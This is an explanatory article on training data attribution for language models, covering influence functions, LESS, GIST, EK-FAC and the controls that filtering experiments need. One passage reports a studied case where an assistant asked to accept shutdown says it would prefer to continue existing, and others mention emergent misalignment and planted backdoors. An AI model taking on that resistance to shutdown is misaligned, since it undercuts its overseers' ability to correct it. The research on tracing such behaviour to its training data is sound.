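# Choosing and removing training data by influence scores, and whether models change as the scores predict

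## What an influence score predicts, and how retraining tests it

Training data attribution studies how particular training examples affect what a machine-learning model does. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the model gives high probability to the text in its training set. Chat models usually then go through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and responses. Much of what the finished model does, such as declining certain requests or writing in bullet points, comes from this training data. An attribution method gives each training example a number that estimates how much the example contributes to one such behavior.

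Suppose influence scores identify a thousand training examples as the main source of a model's bad habit. A developer can delete those examples and train the same starting model again on the rest. If the scores are right, the new model should show less of the habit. This is called retraining, and it is the most direct test of an attribution method, but it takes so much compute that many papers on attribution omit it.

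*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods on language models, defines such a method as one that takes a set of training examples, a set of reference examples and a model's parameters, and returns a score for each training example. The training examples are the candidate pool, from which the developer will later select or remove examples. The reference examples are the query set, a small collection of prompts and responses that represents the behavior in question.

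The calculation also needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and behaviors rarely do. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied abstention, which is declining to answer when a question has no reliable answer. A model either abstains or doesn't, so they needed a proxy, meaning a differentiable quantity that stands in for the behavior. They collected 300 queries, such as one asking how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world, and paired them with responses that decline. Their proxy was the average log-probability the model gives to those responses. In most work, the proxy is the loss on the query set.

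An influence score estimates how the target behavior, as measured by the proxy, would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. A positive score predicts an increase in the behavior. In the data of Luo and colleagues, one example with a positive score is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response explaining that a fictional character has none. One example with a negative score is a question about whether two musical works are alike "or not something you know", with a response that goes straight into a confident comparison.

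### Deriving the influence function

The best-known influence score is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought from robust statistics into deep learning. The derivation takes three steps. Let the candidate pool hold $N$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and let the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measure how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ fits example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss

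$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become $\theta(\epsilon)$, which minimize $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. At a minimum the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every parameter, is zero:

$$\nabla R(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$, and setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives the rate at which the optimum moves:

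$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. What remains is to pass from the parameters to the proxy $f(\theta)$ by the chain rule:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

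The rightmost factor in the formula is the push that training on $z$ gives to the parameters. The inverse curvature then scales this push, so the parameters move much further where the rest of the data hardly constrain them than where the loss curves sharply. The leftmost factor converts the movement into a change in the proxy.

Gradient similarity is an influence score that takes less computation because it leaves out the curvature and compares the two gradients directly. Koh and Liang examined the effect of this omission in a small classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the curvature term, every training image with the same label as the test image scored as helpful, but when they included the term, many of those images scored as harmful because, for the model, they were quite unlike the test image.

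In the original average each example has weight $1/N$. Deleting an example therefore means setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, and adding a second copy means setting $\epsilon = +1/N$. The forecast for deleting a whole group $S$ is a sum:

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z \in S} I_f(z).$$

This additive forecast rests on a linear approximation that treats each example's contribution as if the other examples were unchanged, which may not hold for real groups. The same approximation applies if a developer multiplies the group's weight by $\alpha$ instead of deleting it. The factor $-1/N$ becomes $(\alpha-1)/N$, so doubling the weight should have an effect equal in size to deletion but opposite in direction.

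Influence scores are attractive because they take less compute than retraining. The product of the inverse curvature and the proxy's gradient needs computing only once per proxy, and scoring each example then takes one gradient and one dot product. For a large model, the curvature matrix $H$ is too big to write out, let alone invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used a factored approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately, to compute scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Other methods, such as LESS (2024), which selects instruction data, use only the gradients.

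The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neural networks violate both conditions, because many parameter settings fit the data equally well and developers stop training before it converges. Grosse and colleagues therefore add a damping term that makes the matrix invertible. Their score then approximates how the parameters would adjust to the reweighted example while staying near where training left them. They checked their scores against this local adjustment, but say they did not examine how well it captures what training would do.

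Papers differ on the sign of influence scores. Koh and Liang take the loss on a test example as $f$, so a positive score means the training example makes the prediction worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) puts a minus sign in front of the same derivative, and there a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also writes the formula without the leading minus. For a proxy such as log-probability, which rises when the loss falls, Koh and Liang's scores need their signs reversed before they are compared with the others.

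### A pool of ten numbers

An example small enough to check by hand shows what the additive forecast gets right and wrong. The candidate pool is ten numbers, eight 0s and two 5s. The model is a single parameter $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, so training sets $\theta$ to the mean of the pool, which is 1. The behavior of interest is the value of $\theta$.

The curvature of this loss is 1 everywhere. For a 5, the gradient of the loss at the trained value is $1 - 5 = -4$, and the influence score is 4. For a 0, the gradient is $1 - 0 = 1$, and the score is −1. Dividing each score by ten and changing its sign gives the forecast for deleting one example, which is −0.4 for a 5 and +0.1 for a 0.

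| Deleted | Forecast change in the mean | True change |
|---|---|---|
| One 0 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| One 5 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| Both 5s | 2 × (−0.4) = −0.80 | −1.00 |
| All eight 0s | +0.80 | +4.00 |

Every forecast has the right direction but is too small, and the shortfall grows with the share of the pool removed. This is because the forecast divides by the original ten numbers, while the new mean divides by however many are left. Deleting both 5s leaves eight numbers, so the true change is 10/8 of the forecast. This is the only source of error because, unlike language model training, this problem has one optimum, exact curvature and no randomness in training.

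### Explaining a model and predicting the next one

Grosse and colleagues used influence functions mainly to explain model outputs. In one query, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring training passages shared little with the query beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues took this and similar cases as a sign that the model was imitating stories and descriptions, and that sophisticated planning was not needed to explain the answer.

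That is evidence about an existing model. Nobody trained a model without the Hal passage, so we don't know what it would reply. There is some reason to expect that deleting a few top passages would change little, because Grosse and colleagues found influence spread over a great many sequences, with a heavy tail but no small group that accounted for typical behavior. They could also search only part of the training corpus. Despite both limits, the scores can still help explain a reply, but they aren't a sound basis for deciding which data to delete.

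An influence score predicts the result of a new training run on a changed pool of data. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tabular data that learn from synthetic tasks, aims to predict the removal effect, defined as the causal effect of deleting a given set of tasks under a given training algorithm. This effect depends on the algorithm as well as the tasks, so the same deletion could have a different effect with another optimizer or training length.

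Koh and Liang did an early test of whether influence scores predict the results of retraining. For a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, they took one misclassified test image, found the 500 training images with the largest scores, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the loss matched closely. They also tested a small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, that had not converged. Over its 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. That is a strong result for a model that breaks the theory's assumptions, but the test was mild compared with data filtering, because each trial removed only one image and continued training from the network's existing parameters instead of starting over. They left open how well the scores predict larger changes, such as the effect of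 a whole group of hospital patients on a model.

Retraining can also show, without influence scores, which data taught a model something. Sindlinger and colleagues split a corpus into sentences that have some property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and sentences that do not. They train one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. If only the first model learns the property, the removed sentences are the source, and one can then check whether they score highly. This check is useful because a sentence can score highly for a query by sharing some other feature with it that tends to occur alongside the property. In their experiments, the high-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always have the property.

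For AI alignment, the effort to make systems behave as their developers intend, prediction is more valuable than explanation because developers would rather know which data will produce a bad behavior before training than after the model has learned it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes this use as a go/no-go check before fine-tuning, after which developers filter out the rows that look responsible. It reports that its forecaster, which reads the data and does not rely on gradients, could flag harmful rows in a public chat dataset that had already passed OpenAI's own filter for fine-tuning data.

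### Four grades of success

"The scores worked" can mean several things, and the claims differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest prediction is that selection by score beats random selection. To test it, a researcher retrains one model without the top-scoring tenth of the pool and another without a random tenth, then compares the two. Luo and colleagues call the difference the selection advantage. A ranking that passes this test carries some information about the behavior, but it need not rest on a theory of training. A keyword search can pass if the responsible examples happen to share a word.

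A stronger claim is that the scores predict the direction of change at both ends of the ranking, so that deleting the most positive examples weakens the behavior and deleting the most negative strengthens it. Luo and colleagues call this directional effectiveness and test it by upweighting examples as well as deleting them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) likewise removes either the most or the least influential part of a set of harmful advice. The negative end matters because almost any deletion might weaken a behavior that the model learns in fine-tuning. If the behavior gets stronger after a deletion, the change is much harder to attribute to having less data.

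If the scores track real effects, deleting 25% of the pool should change the model more than deleting 10%, and tripling the weight of the chosen examples should change it more than doubling it. Luo and colleagues varied the weight $\alpha$ and found no consistent pattern of this kind. Deletion experiments need to compare against random deletion of the same amount of data each time, since the effect of random deletion may also vary with the amount deleted.

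The most demanding claim is that the score correctly predicts the size of the change. In the pool of ten numbers, the predicted change was too small, at −0.8 against a true −1.0. A high correlation between predicted and actual changes does not show that the sizes are right, because predictions that were all exactly half the true size would still correlate perfectly. Koh and Liang had this problem with a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. Their predictions considerably overstated the actual changes until they computed the scores on a smoothed version of the loss.

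Many scores in current use cannot forecast the size of a change, even in principle. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale gradients to unit length so that a few extreme examples do not dominate the ranking, and *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* standardizes the scores across the training set. Both steps are sensible for ranking, but they remove the units needed to forecast size. The proxy adds another difficulty, because the influence function provides no way to convert a forecast in log-probability per token into a forecast of how often a model abstains.

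Tests of influence scores are limited partly because retraining takes so much compute. Jiao and colleagues note that deleting each example and retraining to measure its effect is impractical for language models, and that even the usual approximations need hundreds of training runs. Their benchmark instead tests whether the scores are useful for a task, such as picking fine-tuning data. This is a reasonable test, but good results on it are mostly evidence that the scores are useful, and weaker evidence that models change as the scores predict.

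### What a fair experiment controls for

Every filtering experiment needs random deletion as a control. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested filtering on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats, then removed 6,000 examples by various methods and retrained.

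| Selection of the 6,000 removed | Risky-finance examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

Compared with the unfiltered model, filtering with EK-FAC cut misaligned answers by 6.6 points. Random deletion cut them by 4.8 points, so most of the apparent benefit came from training on half as much data. *Alignment Forecasting* includes a control run on a random half of the data to test whether less data alone reduces misalignment.

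A random set can also be the wrong comparison if it is too easy to beat. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, every synthetic task is labeled with the mechanisms that generated it, such as missing values. Removing tasks with a given mechanism may well change the related behavior, but the labels alone would be enough to choose those tasks. So the random set comes from tasks with the same mechanism, and the comparison tests whether the scores identify which of those tasks affect the behavior most.

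The next control is a low-compute selector, which ranks examples without estimating the effect of training on them. It can be a probe (a linear classifier on the model's internal activations), an LLM judge (a language model that marks each example against a rubric), or BM25, a standard keyword search that is the usual choice in work on facts. Jiao and colleagues complain that the attribution literature tends to overlook such baselines, and they found that the baselines matched or beat attribution methods in some applications. The baseline needs to suit the data, though. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* measures harmfulness by the log-probabilities of WildGuard, a moderation classifier. Every example in that dataset is harmful, and WildGuard labels them all as harmful, so its log-probabilities give little basis for ranking them. The paper acknowledges that better baselines probably exist.

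The mixture of finance advice and ordinary chat is a positive control, a case in which the responsible data are known beforehand. If a method fails on it, the method's failure on a subtler behavior reveals little about that behavior. In the table, EK-FAC barely improved on chance, while the probe and the judge did better. The table also shows that finding the bad examples is an imperfect substitute for retraining. The activation method caught about 200 fewer of them than EK-FAC did, but after retraining its model gave half as many misaligned answers. The control is also easy, because the bad examples make up half the dataset and come from a single source. Even a perfect result is therefore little evidence that a method would work on a behavior whose causes are scattered across the pool.

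Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, and researchers fix it by setting a random seed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trains its models at eight seeds each. The control models, trained with no data removed, answered between 80% and 92% of 50 factual queries correctly. Two single runs on identical data could therefore differ by 12 points, which could be mistaken for the effect of removing data. Using the same seed or the same data order for both models in a comparison, as Luo and colleagues do with data order, removes part of this variation. Repeating the comparison over several seeds shows how much remains.

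Finally, the query set should have no prompts in common with the evaluation. Data chosen to raise the probability of 300 particular responses may have no more general effect. Luo and colleagues use abstention queries that overlap with neither the fine-tuning data nor the evaluation sets. Their evaluation counts how often the retrained model declines unanswerable questions, so it measures the behavior itself rather than the proxy.

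A poor proxy for the behavior being studied can make an influence method look worse than it is. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's answers, and tests which scores rank the planted examples highest. Gradient similarity computed on the loss of the whole response, the usual choice, scored 0.095 on a standard measure of ranking quality, slightly worse than the 0.105 of a random order. The same method scored 0.296 when computed on the margin by which the model prefers one answer.

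### How much 100 prompts can show

Even with every control in place, an evaluation is a sample. Suppose each retrained model answers 100 prompts, each answer either shows the behavior or does not, and both models show it about half the time. The standard error of each rate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 points. The standard error of the difference is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, about 7 points, and the usual 95% threshold is

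$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100} + \frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.14.$$

With 100 prompts per model and rates near 50%, the measured rates of two models must differ by about 14 points before the difference can be distinguished from sampling noise. A true difference of exactly 14 points would cross that threshold only about half the time, and a four-in-five chance of detection requires a true difference of nearly 20 points. Lowering the threshold to 5 points takes roughly 770 prompts per model. Rarer behaviors are less noisy in absolute terms, so near a rate of 10% the threshold with 100 prompts is about 8 points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt can also help, since some prompts draw out the behavior from almost any model.

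Rosser and Lee used 100 questions for each of the seven behaviors in their main experiments. They scored answers on a graded rubric, so the 14-point figure is only a guide to their precision, but it suggests that they could have missed small effects. Their positive control used 800 answers, 100 to each of eight questions. If all 800 were independent, the threshold near those rates would be about 3.3 points, which is larger than the 1.8-point difference between EK-FAC and random deletion. The real threshold is higher because answers to the same question resemble one another.

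Chance can also make an ineffective method look effective when experimenters make many comparisons. Testing four families of methods against random deletion on seven behaviors gives 28 comparisons, and at the 95% level one or two of them should look significant even if no method works.

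## How scores are turned into a training set

To turn influence scores into a training set, a developer must choose which model computes them, at what point in its training, how to combine the scores for different queries, and how many examples to keep. Developers keep the top-ranked examples to add a skill, or delete them to remove a behavior. Much of the later work on fine-tuning data starts from the choices Xia, Malladi and colleagues made in *LESS* (2024).

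The pool held about 270,000 instruction examples from four public datasets, while the query set for each target skill held only a few. For TyDiQA, a reading-comprehension test in nine languages, the query set had nine examples, one per language. The task was to find the 5% of the pool that would teach the skill best.

### From one training step to a score

The influence function estimates where training would end up if an example counted for slightly more. Xia and colleagues start from a narrower question: if the model takes a single training step on example $z$, how does the loss on a query example $q$ change? For a small step, a first-order expansion gives

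$$L(q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx L(q,\theta_t) + \nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$, a step on $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. Substituting this into the expansion gives

$$L(q,\theta_{t+1}) - L(q,\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t\, \nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the step lowers the query loss. This dot product is called gradient similarity, and at this stage it still predicts how much the loss will change. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a dot product of 50, the query loss should fall by 0.001.

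A model usually sees each example once per epoch, which is one pass through the data, and the gradients change as it learns. So the score adds up the products over $N$ epochs:

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i\, \nabla L(q,\theta_i)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint (the saved parameters) after epoch $i$, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during that epoch. The sum comes from TracIn, a 2020 method whose developers used it to find mislabeled training data.

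Developers rarely fine-tune language models with plain gradient descent, however. They use Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter: $m$, the average of recent gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. Apart from a correction that matters mostly in the first steps, Adam's step on $z$ follows $-\Gamma(z,\theta)$, where

$$\Gamma(z,\theta) = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\nabla L(z,\theta)^2 + \epsilon}}$$

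and every operation applies to each parameter separately. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change. Dividing by the square root gives smaller steps to parameters whose gradients are usually large. LESS puts $\Gamma$ in place of the training example's gradient. The query's gradient stays as it is, because the model never takes a training step on the query.

### The pipeline and its cost

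The formula uses checkpoints and values for $m$ and $v$, which exist only after some training. Xia and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up run, fine-tuning the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and saving a checkpoint after each.

In this run, LoRA leaves 135 million trainable parameters in Llama-2-7B, just under 2% of the model. The gradients are still too long to store for every example, so each is multiplied by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers. This works because, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections to enough dimensions approximately preserve the inner products between vectors, up to a common scale.

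The compressed vectors for all examples at all four checkpoints form a gradient store of about 8.9 billion numbers, which takes up 17.7 GB. Computing it takes 48 hours on a single A100 GPU and is the most compute-intensive part of the method. *GIST* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the warm-up takes another 6 hours. Comparing the stored vectors with a query set then takes less than a minute. The store doesn't depend on the query, so a developer who wants to select data for a second skill from the same pool only has to compute gradients for a few new query examples.

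Many target tests consist of subtasks, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LESS averages the query gradients within each subtask, scores every training example against each average, and keeps each example's highest score. An example that helps with law but not chemistry can then rank as high as one that helps a little with everything. LESS trains the final model on the top 5% of the ranking, roughly 13,500 examples.

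### Length bias and the cosine

The published LESS score also differs from the formulas above in how it treats gradient length. A response's loss is the average over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so its gradient is also an average. In a long response, the tokens' gradients partly cancel, which makes the average shorter. Xia and colleagues found that longer responses had shorter gradients across their datasets. When they ranked examples by the plain product, the selected examples averaged between 11 and 20 tokens, depending on the target test, compared with 105 for a random selection. Models trained on these examples did slightly worse on two of the three tests than models trained on randomly selected data.

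They suggest a simple model of the effect, though they doubt its assumptions. In this model, each token's gradient is a direction shared by the whole response plus independent noise. Averaging over $T$ tokens shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, so a 10-token response has about three times as much noise as a 100-token one. Because the noise is as likely to point away from the query as toward it, short responses would be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. A rule that takes only the top would select the short responses whose noise happened to point toward the query.

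The remedy in LESS is to divide out the lengths and use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_{\mathrm{Adam}}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big).$$

With this score, the selected examples averaged 44 tokens for TyDiQA and 101 for BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. They still averaged only 15 for MMLU, which may be appropriate for a test whose answers are single letters. The cosine is a workaround, as Princeton's companion post, *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, acknowledges, because scoring individual tokens would be ideal but required too much computation.

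A cosine score can still rank examples, but it no longer predicts how far the query loss will fall. The same is true of scores based on the unit-length gradients that Sindlinger and colleagues use. Suppose the update for one example has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the query gradient, while the update for another has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. Multiplying length by cosine gives 2.0 and 0.8, so a step on the first example should lower the query loss two and a half times as much, yet the second ranks far higher by cosine.

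Going back to the plain product would not let the scores predict the results of retraining either, because the expansion covers only one optimization step. A different example at step 10 would change the parameters, and therefore the gradients, at every later step. Xia and colleagues write that their formulation "does not permit counterfactual reasoning", and explain that it allows such reasoning only for one step at a time. Retraining can test whether data chosen by LESS work better than random data, but the scores don't predict how much better.

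### Scores that depend on the data they select

The sum over checkpoints is circular because the scores are supposed to determine the training data, but every checkpoint after the first epoch already depends on that data. Adam's $m$ and $v$ also depend on it, since they accumulate gradients from earlier steps. Xia and colleagues avoid this circularity with the warm-up run, so their scores estimate how much each example would help a model that is learning from a random sample. The final model learns from selected examples instead. If these have a lot in common, the model may soon learn what they share, and the rest would then help less than their scores predict.

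It is hard to say how much the choice of checkpoint matters, but the effect can be large. When Min and colleagues selected data for TyDiQA with their own method, the model reached 69.2% using scores from the first epoch of warm-up and 64.3% using scores from the fourth. But Xia and colleagues got better results by summing over four checkpoints than by using one.

Another solution is to compute new scores while the final model trains. *OPUS* (2026) does this in pretraining, comparing candidate sets at every step by their estimated effect on the next update. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) does it in fine-tuning. The scores are then computed on the model being trained, but some circularity remains within each step, because the scores depend on Adam's scaling, which depends on the examples chosen for the batch. Both methods hold the scaling fixed while they choose. *Filter-then-Weight* justifies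 this by arguing that the running average of squared gradients, which sets the scaling, changes slowly between steps.

Selecting examples during training ties the choice to a single run, so a developer has no fixed list to inspect beforehand or reuse with another model.

### Scoring with curvature

The influence function takes a different route, because it includes the curvature of the training loss. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) places the options in one family, in which the score has the form

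$$\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top} P\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

and the methods differ in the matrix $P$. If $P$ is the identity, the score is plain gradient similarity. Adam corresponds to a diagonal $P$, which rescales each parameter separately and, in *SAFE-DRIFT*, leaves out the running average $m$. The curvature-based version uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the parameters, alone and in combination.

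A model with two parameters shows why the combinations matter. Let the curvature matrix have 1s on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, so that the two parameters can largely substitute for each other. Let the query gradient be $(1, 0)$ and the training gradient $(0.5, 1)$. Their plain product is 0.5, which predicts that the example helps. Rescaling by the diagonal changes nothing, since both diagonal entries are 1. With the full inverse the score is

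$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 - 0.9 \times 1}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx -2.1,$$

which predicts that the example hurts.

EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used to make this inverse feasible to compute, treats each layer separately. When a layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by its weights, the gradient for those weights is the product of $a$ and a second vector $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. EK-FAC also treats $a$ and $\delta$ as roughly independent, so the layer's curvature splits into two much smaller matrices, $A$ (the average of $aa^{\top}$) and $S$ (the average of $\delta\delta^{\top}$). For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 34 million.

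To apply the inverse to a layer's gradient $G$, the method rotates $G$ into the eigenvectors $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ of the two small matrices, divides each entry by the curvature in that direction, and rotates back:

$$\tilde G = Q_S^{\top} G\, Q_A, \qquad \tilde G_{jk} \rightarrow \frac{\tilde G_{jk}}{\Lambda_{jk} + \lambda}, \qquad G_{\text{new}} = Q_S\, \tilde G\, Q_A^{\top}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the damping term. The older K-FAC estimates each $\Lambda_{jk}$ from the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$, whereas EK-FAC uses the average squared gradient measured along each rotated direction.

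The two routes also differ in the model they start from. An influence function usually takes a model already trained on the whole pool and estimates the effect of a small change to that pool. This suits deletion, since the developer already has the trained model and needs no warm-up, but it suits selection less well. Keeping 5% of a pool means deleting 95% of it, a very large change for a linear approximation. LESS was built for selection, but its scores describe steps taken during a different training run. Neither method gives a principled estimate of how a model trained only on the chosen 5% will behave.

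### From a ranking to a set

Taking the top-ranked examples can produce a poor dataset even when the scores are good. For example, someone might have to choose two of five training examples for two queries.

| Example | Similarity to query A | Similarity to query B | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

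Ranking by the maximum, as LESS does, selects examples 1 and 2, which both serve query A, leaving query B with no example. The maximum lets an example qualify by scoring high on a single query, but it doesn't guarantee that every query gets an example. If similarities are higher for some queries than for others, examples for those queries can fill the whole budget. *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* (2026) credits the work on BIDS, a 2025 method, with identifying a bias of this kind.

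Greedy round-robin avoids the problem by cycling through the queries, each time selecting the remaining example most similar to the current query, until the budget runs out. In the table, this selects examples 1 and 4.

Neither rule checks whether the chosen examples repeat one another. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that two identical examples would receive the same high score, as though the second taught the model as much as the first. Optimal transport evaluates the set as a whole. It treats the queries as piles of material and looks for the way to move them onto the training examples with the least total distance between query and example. *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* favors this approach because scoring examples one at a time doesn't show how the chosen data as a whole compare with the skills the target task requires.

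Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, compared such rules using the same LESS features, so any difference in results came from the rule. They tested round-robin, the LESS maximum and three rules that draw on optimal transport. Unbalanced optimal transport can leave part of a query's weight unassigned if no example is close to the query. KNN-Uniform spreads each query's weight evenly over its nearest examples, while KNN-KDE gives less weight to examples in crowded regions, where near-duplicates are likely. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from Tulu V2, a public instruction dataset, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each selection for five target tasks.

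On the Tulu V2 candidate pool, round-robin tended to do best at the smaller budgets, and optimal transport and KNN-KDE at the larger ones. A plausible reason is that round-robin must keep selecting examples for a query after the relevant ones have run out, whereas unbalanced transport can stop. The LESS maximum did worse than the other rules on three of the five tasks, and Nayak and colleagues suspect it picked examples close to only some of the queries. On another candidate pool, Dolci Instruct, no rule showed a consistent advantage at any budget. These results are fairly good evidence against using the maximum on Tulu V2, but they don't support recommending any one rule for every pool.

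The choice of rule must matter less as the budget approaches the size of the pool, since every rule then selects nearly everything. Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much a set chosen for closeness to the queries can improve on a random one. The bound's leading term is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the budget and $d$ the number of feature dimensions. With the 8,192 dimensions of LESS, that term falls by less than 0.04% as the budget grows from 500 to 10,000 examples. The measured advantage over random selection on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, shrinks far more. The bound can explain this only if the features vary in far fewer dimensions, which Nayak and colleagues think is possible.

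### GIST and the coupling of parameters

Min and colleagues object to the diagonal scaling that LESS takes from Adam. LoRA adds the product of two small trained matrices to each frozen weight matrix, so the effect of changing an entry in one small matrix depends on the entries in the other. Min and colleagues prove that this structure generally creates off-diagonal curvature, as in the two-parameter example, which a diagonal matrix can't represent.

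Their method, GIST, drops Adam's scaling and works with the directions that the queries have in common. After one epoch of warm-up on 5% of the pool, it stacks the gradients of all query examples into a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which those gradients vary most. It keeps the leading ones, 150 for MMLU and 9 for TyDiQA. If $\Pi$ is the projection onto these directions, a training example's score is

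$$\max_{q}\ \cos\big(\Pi\nabla L(z,\theta),\ \Pi\nabla L(q,\theta)\big),$$

and the top 5% again forms the training set.

GIST's score is at best a loose approximation of the influence function, although Min and colleagues derive it from one. Their ideal score uses the curvature of the loss on the query set, while the influence function uses the curvature of the training loss, which determines where the parameters settle. GIST also selects directions and weights them equally instead of dividing by the curvature. Because it takes the cosine after the projection, an example can score close to 1 even if nearly all of its gradient lies outside the chosen directions. GIST scores therefore contain even less information about the size of an effect than LESS scores do.

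Min and colleagues report that, across three target tests, data chosen with GIST produced average gains 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than data chosen with LESS, depending on the model, though LESS did better on some individual tests. GIST took 13.5 GPU hours, compared with 54 for LESS. Nearly all of that difference comes from computing gradients at one checkpoint instead of four, since the decomposition takes about a minute at most.

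They also report that GIST stores 217 MB where LESS needs 75 GB, about 350 times as much. Xia and colleagues reported 17.7 GB for a pool of the same size, which is closer to 80 times as much. A GIST store is small partly because it keeps only the directions relevant to tasks known in advance. A new task requires new directions, so a developer who hasn't kept the original gradients must spend another 12 hours recomputing them. If tasks arrive one at a time, GIST takes more total computing time than LESS from the fifth task onward.

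### Weighting examples and estimating their gradients

So far each example is either in the training set or out of it. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, look instead for the weights $w$ that would make one training step on the pool lower the query loss as much as possible. They expand the query loss to second order, which for plain gradient descent means minimizing

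$$-p^{\top} w + \frac{\eta}{2}\, w^{\top} Q\, w.$$

Each entry of $p$ is an example's gradient similarity to the query set. The matrix $Q$ describes how pairs of examples interact through the curvature of the query loss. Unlike the additive scores in LESS, the formula can therefore discount two examples that change the model in the same way.

Solving this directly gave poor weights. In a small linear test, some weights were negative, and the solution stopped being useful after one step. Nikdan and colleagues therefore require the weights to be non-negative with a fixed sum, and add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to spread them out.

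In practice much of the machinery then falls away. With their small learning rate the term containing $Q$ is negligible, so they leave it out. The remaining problem has the solution

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p_i - \tau}{\lambda}\right),$$

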